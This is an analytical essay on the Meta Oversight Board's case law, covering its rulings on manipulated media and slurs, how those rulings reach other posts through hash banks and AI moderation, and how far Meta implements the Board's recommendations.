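Meta's Manipulated Media policy at the time covered only video that had been made or altered with artificial intelligence and that showed people saying words they had not said. The Biden clip met neither condition, because it was made with ordinary editing and showed an act rather than speech, so the panel upheld Meta's decision. The majority added that viewers could easily see that the footage was looped. A minority argued that the clip could still mislead an average user and so fell within the spirit of the policy.

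On the caption, the majority relied on an exception in the bullying rules that protects criminal allegations against adults, even when the allegations express contempt. The minority argued that an accusation with fabricated evidence was no longer an allegation but a malicious personal attack. Some members would have removed the post whatever the policy allowed, because they thought that a false video that looks like proof of a serious crime is not protected speech and that no milder measure would prevent the harm.

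The part of the ruling that mattered later was not needed to decide the case. The panel called Meta's policy incoherent. Meta had published it in two places with different wording, and one version seemed to have its key condition backwards, so the policy failed the requirement of legality. Its only stated purpose was to stop people from being misled, which the panel held is not by itself a legitimate aim, although protecting the right to vote and to take part in public affairs is. It also relied on removal where a label would usually be enough. The panel advised Meta to extend the rule to audio and to invented acts, apply it regardless of the technique used, and label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. It advised against including photographs for now, because if Meta labelled only a small share of them, people might trust the unlabelled ones.

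In American legal terms, the holding was that a looped clip made without AI did not break a rule limited to AI-generated speech, and the rest of the decision was comment in passing. Meta then replaced that rule with one under which it labels realistic images, video and audio, however they were made, if they carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The holding then had nothing to apply to, but the passing comments guided the later cases.

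### From Kurdistan to the Philippines

In October 2024, less than two weeks before parliamentary elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a news outlet tied to the Kurdistan Democratic Party posted a two-minute audio clip to its four million Facebook followers. In it, Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers from the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, purportedly discussed rigging the vote. The post got about 200,000 views. Meta had already asked a news organisation and one of its "trusted partners", outside groups that advise it, to assess the same audio in three other posts. They found stilted dialogue and disjointed background sound, and detection software also pointed to a fake. Meta labelled some of the posts with that audio but not this one.

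The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, published in June 2025, overturned that decision and ordered a label. Meta has three labels. It applies "AI Info" to images in which its software finds signs of AI generation, and to posts whose authors disclose it. It uses "High Risk" to warn viewers that content may have been digitally created or altered, and "High Risk AI" to tell them that content was created or altered with AI. The panel found that the clip qualified for "High Risk" because it concerned an election, was likely to deceive, and showed reliable signs of fabrication.

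Meta argued that labelling every copy would put a warning on posts that were debunking the clip. The panel rejected this as unsupported and drew on the Biden ruling at each step. It cited that ruling to support its points that protecting participation in public affairs is a legitimate aim and that audio gives listeners fewer clues than video. Most importantly, the Biden panel had recommended that Meta label "all identical instances" of manipulated media, and Meta had agreed. The later panel treated Meta's selective labelling as a breach of that commitment.

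The most forceful use of precedent here therefore rests on Meta's own commitment. The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta, and the charter's sentence on precedent applies only to the Board. But once Meta had accepted a recommendation, a later panel could argue that the company should keep its commitment, which is a stronger argument than saying that an earlier panel of five thought the advice wise. This argument is available only when Meta has accepted the advice.

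The panel also treated a passing remark as a holding. It wrote that in the Biden case the Board "held" that protecting public participation is a legitimate aim, but the Biden panel had decided the case on the wording of Meta's policy and did not need that point. Ordinary courts do this too, and passing remarks often become law through repetition, but a strict common-law judge would object.

A case on nearly the same question followed five months later. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte, and he was flown to The Hague to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. A Facebook user then reshared a video of a crowd in the street, with the word "Netherland" across it and audio of a patriotic Tagalog song and people chanting "Duterte!" The video actually showed an unrelated protest in Serbia. The original post had about 100,000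 views, and Meta's fact-checking partners had rated several similar videos false but had not reviewed this one.

The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, published on 25 November 2025, applied the rule that grew out of the Biden case. The video put new sound on old footage, which did not require AI, so in 2023 Meta's policy would not have covered it, just as it did not cover the looped clip in the Biden case. Under the new rule the video counted as digitally altered, and the panel found that Meta should have given it a "High Risk" label.

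Meta had given a new reason for not applying the label. It reserved the label for posts close to a "critical event", by which it meant the midterm elections in May. Those were two months after the post, which left time for others to correct the falsehood. The panel pointed out that the public rule did not include this condition. It also considered the arrest of a former head of state a critical event, and criticised Meta for recognising only elections. The panel observed that the most detailed public description of Meta's labels was in the Board's own Kurdistan decision, so anyone who wanted to know the rule had to read the Board's case law.

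The two rulings agree about the law but differ in outcome. In the Kurdistan case the panel found that a label was due, overturned Meta's decision and required the label. In the Duterte case the panel also found that a label was due, but it upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, and its order does not mention a label. The Duterte panel cited the Kurdistan ruling several times but did not explain the difference, though coherence requires a stated reason for treating like cases differently. It may have thought it was reviewing only the choice between leaving the post up and removing it, while the Kurdistan panel reviewed the refusal to label. The Duterte post was also eight months old by then, and a label would have reached few people. But the charter lets the Board reverse a designation as well as a removal, so the panel had the power to order a label.

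The Biden panel warned that labelling only a small share of content could make unlabelled posts look trustworthy, and for that reason it advised Meta to keep photographs out of the policy. Two later panels quoted this warning to argue for doing more. The Kurdistan panel used it to support labelling every copy of the same audio, and the Duterte panel used it to support better tools for fact-checkers. All three arguments are reasonable and rest on the same idea, but neither later panel mentioned that the Biden panel had used the warning to argue for restraint.

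When the question of remedy came up again in 2026, the Board returned to the Kurdistan approach, which makes the Duterte order look like the exception. An account that posed as a news outlet but was run by someone in the Philippines had posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa during the 2025 conflict with Iran. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reports that the video drew more than 700,000 views and that the Board overturned Meta's refusal to apply a high-risk label. The Oversight Board (2026) found a material risk of misleading the public at a critical time, but not the risk of imminent physical harm or violence that would have justified removal.

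### The councillor's voice

The most divided decision in this line of cases came on 17 September 2026. A Facebook album from November 2025 included a video in which a Scottish Labour councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women", since white people did that too. Her lips and the sound did not quite match. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence, and another item in the album showed and named several women, including her, at a protest against the far right. She and another user reported the video, but Meta's systems did not send it to a reviewer, and the other user took the case to the Board.

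Meta defended its inaction under three policies. Its bullying rules protect private adults, but not public figures, from unwanted manipulated imagery. Its hateful conduct rules forbid attacks on people for characteristics such as their origin, and Meta read the sentence as a claim about some refugees, not refugees in general. On misinformation, Meta argued that no trusted partner had flagged the video, that the councillor was not a candidate in the May 2026 elections, and that the video was probably meant as comedy and so unlikely to deceive. It did not think the video deserved a label.

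The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) overturned Meta's decision and ordered the company to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the majority read the sentence at issue as accusing refugees as a group of grave crimes. A minority thought that the video targeted the politician and the opinions it attributed to her, and that the bar for removing political speech should be higher. The Board did agree with Meta on bullying, because elected officials have less protection from it than private people.

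The members also split over misinformation. The majority concluded that the misinformation rules did not justify removal and that the video should have had the "High Risk AI" label. Some members thought that label too restrictive and preferred "AI Info". Others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because the harm was serious and partly because Meta applies very few AI labels in practice.

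The removal is consistent with the Biden ruling, even though that ruling left a faked video up. The earlier panel advised labelling manipulated media "when no other policy violation is present". In 2024 the majority checked the caption for another violation and found that the bullying rules allowed it. In 2026 the majority found a violation in the words of the fake. Both outcomes depended on whom the words attacked, a president in 2024 and refugees in 2026.

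The "Two Buttons" case is a harder comparison. In both cases, a post repeated an ugly statement, and the dispute was over whether the poster held that view or was attributing it to someone else to mock them. In 2021 the majority took the context to show satire and restored the post. In 2026 Meta argued that the post was comedy, but the majority took the words at face value. Differences between the posts could justify this. A cartoon is recognisable as a joke, while a faked recording imitates a real statement, and some viewers may have believed that the councillor had said it. A precedent system depends on panels explaining such differences, so that the next moderator who has to judge a fake quotation knows which case to follow.

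On the same day, the Board ordered the removal of a second AI video, which ridiculed a young Muslim woman in Europe who campaigns for education about menstrual health. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated imagery did not cover false depictions of someone's conduct. In 2024, the Biden panel had criticised a different policy for the same gap between faked words and faked acts. Three months before the Board ordered the campaigner video removed, its *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* had asked for stronger protection of people who are not public figures. The Board has therefore begun to separate deception of the public from injury to the person depicted, which the Biden ruling treated together. Labels address the deception but do little for someone whose image millions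 of people have already laughed at.

### Whether a rule has emerged

These decisions follow a fairly definite rule, and no panel since 2024 has departed from it. Manipulated media that breaks no other rule stays up, with a visible label if it is likely to deceive the public about something important. The technique used does not matter, and the label is justified as a way to protect people's participation in public life.

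Part of this consistency comes from Meta rewriting its policy to provide for labels. After that, a panel that had never heard of the Biden case would probably have reached the same results by reading the policy. Precedent itself affected the results in a few places where Meta's practice was narrower than its published rule, such as its refusal to label every copy of the Kurdish audio.

The circumstances that warrant a label have also become steadily less exceptional. The Kurdish audio appeared days before an election, the Duterte video followed an arrest, and the Haifa video accompanied a war. The councillor was not standing for election, and the background was a long-running argument about housing for asylum seekers. Each case extends the previous one slightly, as common-law judges extend a rule. In September 2026 the Board recommended that Meta make this broadening explicit by no longer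 tying "High Risk" labels to crises or elections.

The Board's view of what a label should do to a post has changed more abruptly. The Biden panel recommended labels partly because they would make full warning screens unnecessary, and it worried about Meta's practice of showing some posts to fewer people without telling their authors. The Kurdistan panel found labelling proportionate partly because a label neither lowers a post in people's feeds nor keeps it out of recommendations. The Duterte panel accepted that Meta's temporary demotion of the video was in line with the company's usual practice, but repeated its "deep concern" about unclear demotion rules. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the majority wanted Meta's algorithms to reduce the distribution of high-risk content and wanted some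 of it behind a screen that users must click through. TecnoAndroid also lists a ban on earning money from labelled posts and rising penalties for people who share them repeatedly.

The majority's reason was that Meta's safeguards had been "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" as AI-generated material multiplied. A change in the facts is a reasonable ground for changing course, and convincing fakes were far easier to make by 2026 than in 2023. But the new advice undermines the earlier approvals, in which panels found the label proportionate because it added information to a post that otherwise circulated freely. If Meta accepts the advice, a label will also reduce the author's audience and income, and a later panel cannot simply cite the Kurdistan ruling to show that labelling is the mild option.

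The Board has not settled how to treat satire. In April 2026, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), it took up an eight-second clip of Péter Magyar in an exaggerated rage about automated campaign calls. In the Biden case, a majority of the Board had thought an obvious alteration unlikely to mislead. Every case in this line has touched on how obvious a fake must be, and to whom, but the Board has not set a test.

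### Slurs

The Board's decisions on slurs are older and more consistent. In January 2021 it upheld the removal of a post that used a demeaning Russian nickname for Azerbaijanis. That September it restored a video of Colombian protesters chanting a homophobic slur at President Iván Duque. The Board accepted that the word was on Meta's list of forbidden slurs, but found the protest newsworthy enough to allow the video. In 2022 it ruled against the removal of an Instagram post that listed Arabic insults for effeminate men so that gay people could reclaim them. Meta's rules already had an exception for slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, and the reviewers had missed it.

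These results are easy to reconcile. A slur aimed at a group comes down, a slur in a report of something important may stay, and a slur that its targets have reclaimed stays. This consistency reflects Meta's written exceptions at least as much as any reasoning from case to case. The Board will also find it hard to build on these decisions. In 2026 it considered five positive uses of slurs, but in a summary decision, which sets no precedent. Meta was still removing such posts, which reflects its enforcement more than the Board's doctrine. In the earlier rulings, the Board interpreted a hate speech policy that Meta rewrote in January 2025. Since a precedent is persuasive when the "applicable policies" are similar, Meta can weaken one by editing the policy it interprets.

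In the Kurdistan case, the Oversight Board cited its 2022 ruling on Arabic insults to argue that warning labels should be available in Sorani Kurdish. It cited the ruling because the 2022 panel had also recommended translating some of Meta's internal guidance into Arabic.

### What studies of the whole record have found

Scholars have mostly studied the Board's decisions as case law. *Mapping the Jurisprudence of the Facebook Court* (Huang, 2024) covers the first three years and finds that the Board generally follows the European approach to free speech, which weighs the value of the speech against the reason for restricting it and is relatively tolerant of regulation. The Board combines this with a rigorous version of the "least intrusive means" requirement, which Huang associates with American law. It has also adapted doctrines designed for governments to a private company, and it uses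 requests for information, repeated review and policy advice to strengthen its supervision of Meta. The manipulated-media cases of 2024 and 2025 fit this description, since the least-intrusive-means requirement led each panel to choose labels over removal.

Barata reviewed the sources the Board used in 28 rulings and found that it relies mainly on Articles 19 and 20 of the UN covenant, which it interprets using the official commentary of the UN Human Rights Committee and the reports of the UN's expert on free expression. On hate speech it uses the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN text on when speech amounts to incitement. The panels also consider rights to life, privacy, health, equality and political participation. Their reasoning is limited by the facts that Meta supplies. Barata reports that when the Board asked whether Israel had requested the removal of posts about the fighting of spring 2021,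 Facebook declined to answer part of the question and, the Board noted, gave no specific reason.

Relying on the same sources of law does not guarantee consistent answers. Barata cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who has warned that international human rights law gives platforms limited practical guidance in many difficult cases. Helfer and Land report that some participants in the 2019 consultation shared this worry, and they take seriously the objection that a private body may not be able to produce norms precise enough to constrain a company. Helfer and Land respond that a growing stock of decisions should gradually show how rules written for states apply to platforms. They think the Board contributes more by developing the law and pressing Meta to improve its processes than by correcting individual errors. When they wrote, the Board was issuing between twelve and sixteen decisions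 a year.

The councillor case is evidence for the sceptics. Members were all supposed to choose the least intrusive effective measure, but their choices for the same short video ranged from a light label to a heavy label to removal. They had to weigh how well each measure would work against how much speech it would restrict, and they disagreed about both. The minority in the Biden case had disagreed with the majority on the same point two and a half years earlier. However, the Board's earlier decisions on manipulated media gave the 2026 panel a presumption in favour of labels, which the human rights test alone would not have supplied, and the majority followed it on misinformation. This is roughly the kind of progress Helfer and Land predicted, though on one subject and after several cases.

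None of these three studies measures whether the Board rules consistently, which would require matching cases on their facts and comparing the rulings. Huang and Barata describe the Board's doctrines and sources, and Helfer and Land argue for a way of understanding the institution. Measuring consistency would be difficult because the Board seldom takes two cases alike enough to match, nobody outside it knows which members decided them, and the official outcomes can mislead. For example, a researcher who sorted decisions into "upheld" and "overturned" would put the Duterte and Kurdistan cases in different categories, although both panels found that Meta had wrongly withheld the same label.

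In a small sample of three rulings (Biden, Kurdistan and Duterte), the Board cites earlier decisions sixteen times, counting each decision once per ruling. Only three of those citations are to rulings on manipulated media. The others support general points about satire, translation, demotion, research tools and the duties of companies. The panels never used these citations to explain why an earlier ruling should not apply, which the panel in the account-ban case did twice.

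## How one ruling is applied to other posts

The Oversight Board relies on Meta to apply its rulings to other posts, and Meta has wide freedom in how far to extend each one. An appeal court similarly relies on lower courts, but a party who thinks a judge has ignored a ruling can appeal.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta has seven days to remove the disputed post, restore it or put it behind a warning screen. It must also check whether "identical content with parallel context" remains on its platforms. If Meta decides that it has the "technical and operational capacity" to treat that content the same way, it must do so promptly. For posts that are merely similar, Meta is expected only to take the Board's decisions into account when it refines its policies. Facebook proposed this arrangement before the Board had any members. In *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board*,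 Brent Harris promised action on the disputed post within a week, but for copies he promised only an assessment of whether the company could act.

### Which posts count as identical

The bylaws' list of definitions does not include "identical" or "parallel context". On an ordinary reading, identical content is the same picture, video or text. A different cartoon with the same message would not be identical, nor would the same slur in a different sentence, although a judge might well apply the earlier ruling to both.

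The condition about context narrows the rule further, with good reason. One person may post a photograph of a massacre to praise the killing and another to condemn it, and a platform that removed the first post should not automatically remove the second. Meta made this kind of argument against labelling every copy of the faked audio from Iraqi Kurdistan. A platform can safely copy a result only if nothing that mattered to the decision has changed. Otherwise someone has to work out whether the Board's reasons still hold, and the rule does not require Meta to do that.

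Many of the Board's cases probably involve posts with few copies. The Biden video had about 30 views, and a poem or a video someone recorded of themselves usually exists only once.

The bylaws also refer to identical content that "remains on Meta". This wording suits an order to remove a post, because the copies to be removed are still on the platform. But when the Board orders a post restored, the people who would benefit most are those whose copies Meta has already taken down. As the Board describes it, the charter has no such limit, and Meta has restored removed copies in practice.

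Meta alone decides which posts are identical, whether the contexts match and whether it can act. It must publish a statement on how it carried out each decision, but the bylaws do not require it to state how many other posts it found or changed. Its lawyers also check any order to restore a post or leave it up, and may block access where the law requires it. A user who thinks their post resembles one the Board restored can only use Meta's normal appeal and, if that fails, ask the Board to choose their case from the half a million submitted each year.

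### Banks, classifiers and language models

Meta finds copies of known pictures with Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of hashes, the signatures that identify each picture. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes in detail how they work. A reviewer picks out an image, software converts it into a hash, and the hash goes into a bank for one policy or part of a policy, such as the ban on supporting criminal organisations. Engineers then choose whether Meta deletes matching posts, adds a warning screen, or leaves them alone because reviewers have already cleared the image. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the platform.

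Banks can spread a correction quickly. In India, a user reported an AI-generated explicit image that resembled a female public figure, and Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), after the Board selected the case but before it ruled, Meta reassessed the post, removed it, disabled the account and added the image to a bank.

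Most posts match nothing in a bank, so Meta also uses classifiers, programs that estimate from past examples how likely a new post is to break a rule. Classifiers do not look up decided cases, so a ruling can change their behaviour only if engineers retrain them or change how they act on their estimates.

Since 2025 Meta has also moved review to large language models. Meta claimed in a report quoted by WYSU (2025) that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left its reviewers more time for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a transition over several years to less human review, with more of it focused on sensitive and difficult posts. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply moderators. Later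 that year, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the models had replaced half of all requests for human review. It also reported that Meta aimed to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

Language models could apply a ruling to many more posts than the identical-content rule does. An image bank repeats one decision on copies of the same image, while a language model applies its reading of a written instruction to every post it reviews. If Meta put the Board's interpretation of a rule into those instructions, the model could apply it to posts that have nothing in common except the rule. A mistaken interpretation would affect just as many posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company's own experts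 write the policies and train and evaluate the systems, so Meta decides what the instructions contain.

### The police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the National Police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The comment broke none of Facebook's rules.

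Meta nevertheless entered the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered such a bank, but the safeguard failed. In January 2022 the software matched the user's 16-month-old comment, which had three views, and Meta removed it. The user appealed, and a reviewer upheld the removal for a different reason, that the cartoon incited violence.

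Other users had also had the image removed. Of these, 215 appealed and 210 won, but each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers at about the time the user's comment was removed, but Meta had still not reviewed the image a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then removed the cartoon from the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

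The cartoon was probably removed far more often than its 215 appeals suggest, because users appealed fewer than one in a hundred of Facebook's removals in 2019. Meta spent a long time verifying the total number of removals for the Board, then forbade the Board to publish it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

In September 2022 the Board overturned the original decision, which Meta had already conceded was a mistake. The Board called the removals "extremely disproportionate", even allowing for the scale at which Meta operates. Meta would use the same kind of bank to apply one of the Board's own rulings to copies of a post, but in this case the bank had applied a reviewer's mistaken decision just as efficiently.

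### Single cases and error rates

Individual appeals corrected the cartoon mistake 210 times without fixing its cause. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that this is a general weakness of judging moderation case by case. Regulators and scholars tend to picture a platform as a rough copy of the courts, with a hierarchy of moderators applying rules to one post after another. They conclude that platforms become accountable by giving users something like a court hearing.

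Douek considers that picture misleading. She describes moderation as "mass speech administration", in which a platform makes the most important decisions before any individual case arises. These include how confident its software must be before it removes a post, which languages get trained reviewers, and which reports to look at first. Correcting individual mistakes afterwards doesn't change those decisions, so she wants regulation to focus on them directly. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, summarises the advice in an early draft as learning from administrative law instead of the judicial process.

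*Governing Online Speech*, an earlier article of hers, explains why. At a platform's scale, some decisions will always be wrong, and the useful questions are how many errors to accept and what kind.

An invented example shows how little case-by-case correction can do by itself. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a year and 2 per cent of the removals are wrong, which makes 20,000 mistakes. If a board issues 40 rulings that year and each one reverses a wrongful removal, it corrects one mistake in 500. If each ruling also restored 100 identical copies, the board would correct about a fifth of the mistakes, but few posts have 100 copies. An engineer who reduced the error rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent would prevent 5,000 wrongful removals.

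Suppose the engineer did this by making the software more cautious, and that it left up 10,000 more posts that break the rules. The exchange is probably worthwhile if those posts are mostly crude jokes, but probably not if they are mostly threats. Five people reviewing one wrongly removed post cannot tell which is the case. The hypothetical million is also small, since Facebook removed that many posts in about an hour at its 2019 rate.

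### What cases can uncover

The Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) quotes a reply to Douek by Klonick, the law professor who observed the Board's creation. Klonick objects that labelling some things "systemic" and others not is not enough to analyse a system. Systems thinking, she writes, takes in "both the ocean and the wave". A single case is also part of the system, and studying one can help us learn how the rest works.

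The cartoon case supports her. Before the ruling, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, observed in a public comment to the Board that Meta published little about the bank (CDT, 2022). The group could not tell whether the bank included hashes from a database that several companies share to detect terrorist material. The Board then asked Meta 26 questions, and Meta answered 24 in full. The public learned from the ruling how images enter a bank, that Meta had alerts for bad entries, and that it had no measure of how accurate the banks were for each policy. An overall error rate might have hidden this episode, because one bad image in one bank hardly moves an average. The case also revealed that the alert had worked but the image had stayed in the bank anyway, which no error rate would show.

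A second reply to Douek is that the Board can use its recommendations to address more than the post under review. After the cartoon ruling, it asked Meta to reassess any banked image that produced many successful appeals, set time limits for removing bad entries, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* records the company's answers as of June 2023. Meta agreed to extend an "appeals circuit breaker" to more of its banks. This feature pauses the matching of an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided they make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that someone can check the image again. Reviewers would also move cleared images to "ignore" banks, so that Meta would not act on later matches. Meta would keep separate time limits for each bank and share them with the Board.

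The circuit breaker addresses the fault the case exposed. If it works as Meta describes, it would have stopped removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal, and it protects users whose posts the Board will never see. But Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse readers, and said it would give no further updates on the request. Without those rates, outsiders cannot check how often the banks still produce errors.

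The Board has also used a single case to seek a review of moderation in entire languages. In a 2021 case about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine* notes that this was much narrower than campaigners had requested. Mnemonic, a group that documents human rights violations, had wanted a full public audit of moderation relating to Palestine.

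### Repeated mistakes with slurs and carousels

In 2025 and 2026 the Board dealt several times with two mistakes it had already identified. One was removing slurs that Meta's rules allow because people use them about themselves or in a positive way. The other concerned carousels, which are Instagram posts with a series of images to swipe through.

The Oversight Board's 2025 ruling *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerned a poem that a user had posted across eight images. Meta's software flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and missed the fourth, which contained one. The moderator who received the second image could not see the other seven. The Board found that it was "virtually impossible" to understand why the slurs were there without seeing the other images. Meta nevertheless removed the image and penalised the user, and another reviewer upheld the decision.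 The Board had found the same fault in an earlier case about photographs of Indigenous women. By the time of the Argentina ruling, Instagram had offered carousels, which are posts with several images, for more than eight years.

The Board recommended that moderators see the whole carousel before deciding, and that Meta check its tools whenever it introduces a new type of post or significantly changes an existing one. Meta answered the Board's questions about when reviewers can see a full carousel but did not let the Board publish the answers, so the public learned only part of what the Board learned about the practice.

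The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, from April 2026, involved both mistakes. A Brazilian user had posted nine images about older lesbian couples whom others had passed off as close friends. Two of the images included "sapatão", a slur that many Brazilian lesbians have reclaimed. Meta removed one of the other images, which didn't contain the slur, and restored it after the Board intervened. The Board wrote of "repeated errors in two areas". GLAAD, an American LGBTQ media advocacy group, told The Advocate that Meta should now fix the problem "on an enterprise level", which is close to Douek's complaint.

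Two months later the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reversed five more removals. The posts included a Greek podcast by a drag queen, a friendly comment in Spanish under a photograph of an Ecuadorian singer's band, and a Hindi video about a nineteenth-century revolutionary. Only one was in English. The identical-content rule could not help these users because their posts had no text or images in common. In each case, Meta's reviewers or software had failed to apply the same exception, a failure the Board had been correcting since its 2022 ruling on reclaimed Arabic insults.

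These repeated mistakes suggest that the Board's advice does not reliably reach the system, but the Board chooses its cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how large the problem is. Meta says its 2025 changes reduced mistakes. The Brazilian carousel also dates from September 2025, so Meta may have had little time to act on the Argentine ruling, though it had had three years to act on the Board's advice about slurs.

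In September 2024 the Board asked for figures that would settle the question, recommending that Meta publish its internal audits of hate speech enforcement in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta agreed to part of this, offering to share global accuracy data with the Board in confidence. It then postponed the work because it had decided to rely more on users' reports and less on automatic detection for many kinds of violation, including hateful conduct. That change illustrates Douek's argument better than any single post does, because it must have altered far more outcomes than a year of rulings, yet no user could have appealed against it. By June 2026 Meta had launched a first version of a new accuracy measure but had not shared any results.

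Meta had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board counted 73 recommendations still in progress in May 2026, some pending since 2023.

### No Kings and the Brazilian election

On Saturday 17 October 2026, with nationwide protests against President Trump planned, Meta temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, the movement behind them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised and blamed automated systems. *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*, in The Korea Times, reports that he said the systems had taken down accounts with very high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The National quotes a statement in which Stone wrote that the spike was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour. By either explanation, the software reacted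 to a pattern of activity and did not judge what the movement was saying.

Days before a runoff election in Brazil, Meta restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva under its fraud policies. Meta said that some of his campaign's advertisements were lost because of technical errors that also affected other countries, and denied favouring either candidate. The country's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally.

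The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded on 20 October with a joint statement about "recurring enforcement failures". They asked why No Kings had not been in cross-check, a Meta programme in which a person reviews decisions against important accounts before they take effect. They also wrote that expert reviewers should have handled the restrictions on Lula's accounts, and that automated tools must take language, nuance and political context into account.

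The Board's statement is not binding, but the Board had few other ways to act. Its bylaws still list profiles, pages and advertisements among the things that users may be able to appeal "in the future", so neither No Kings nor Lula's campaign could have appealed these decisions to it. The public learned what had happened from press coverage and a spokesman's posts, without the kind of questioning that produced the description of the banks in the cartoon case. The statement cites earlier rulings on Iraqi Kurdistan and an Iranian protest slogan, which warned against wrongly removing political speech. Those rulings concerned the meaning of particular posts, so a company could follow them perfectly and still have software that shut down an account for reading too much.

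Advice about how Meta monitors its own enforcement might have made more difference. After the Brazilian election of October 2022, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure whether its election work succeeds and to share the results. Four years later, shortly before another Brazilian runoff, the Board's co-chairs wrote that Meta still cited totals such as the number of accounts it had removed, and had no public measure of how well its enforcement worked.

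## How rulings change the written rules, and who has the last word

Meta says it has carried out the Board's advice on measuring its election work. In June 2025 it told the Board that it had developed a framework with eight "pillars", such as risk management and a responsible approach to generative AI. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's December 2025 review of its first five years, lists the framework among the Board's results, although the Board had not yet seen Meta use it and could not judge whether it worked.

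The Board influences Meta's written rules mostly through recommendations, which ask Meta to change a rule or how it enforces one. Meta may refuse them. A ruling decides what happens to a post. In 2021 the Board reviewed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had called another user a "cowardly bot". *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of the Board's staff, reports that the Board agreed the comment broke Meta's bullying rule but ordered Meta to restore it, because the Board found that the rule restricted speech more than human rights standards allow. The order covered only that comment, and the rule stayed in force for everyone else until Meta chose to change it.

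### From the ruling to Meta's reply

Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to each recommendation. *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), Meta's table of its replies, sorts them into five kinds: Meta will implement the advice in full, will implement it in part, is assessing feasibility, already does what the Board asks, or will take no further action. "In part" means only that Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do related work.

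Changing a rule then takes Meta months or years. Its policy staff consult outside experts and hold internal working groups, while the product and enforcement teams that would apply the new wording estimate its effects. Meta reports on progress until it declares the work complete or stops giving updates. It used to report every quarter, but Meta and the Board agreed to switch to twice a year, partly to give staff more time for the work.

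In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta had agreed to each recommendation. Meta's replies to some early recommendations answered a different question. When the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its Community Standards during the pandemic, Meta replied with a promise about COVID-19 misinformation. The Board set up an implementation committee in July 2021 and hired staff to check what Meta did in response. It now tries to ask for one change at a time, states what evidence would satisfy it, and discusses unclear points with Meta after the ruling.

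The Board's advice on manipulated media has been through this process several times. In April 2024 Meta agreed in full to label every identical copy of a manipulated video. After the Kurdistan ruling the Board had to ask again, in slightly broader terms, and Meta agreed only in part. After the Duterte ruling the Board asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, including what counts as a critical event, and Meta replied in February 2026 that it already did this. After the Haifa ruling the Board asked for a separate Community Standard on AI-generated content, and Meta refused. The panels' advice was fairly consistent, but Meta's replies ranged from full agreement to refusal, and those replies determined what the rules would say.

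### What each side counts as implemented

The published figures for Meta's response to the Board's recommendations count different things. In its five-year review, the Board claimed that Meta had "implemented 75%" of the more than 300 recommendations it had issued, but did not define "implemented". Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, gives 80 per cent of the 326 on record at the end of 2025. The home page of the Oversight Board (2024) still gave 60 per cent in September 2026.

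| Source and date of count | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shiffman and colleagues, December 2023 | The Board has evidence of full implementation | 17% of 242 |
| Shiffman and colleagues, December 2023 | The Board has evidence of full or partial implementation | 27% of 242 |
| Oversight Board, annual report for 2024 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 74% of 317 |
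| Oversight Board, five-year review, December 2025 | "Implemented" | 75% of more than 300 |
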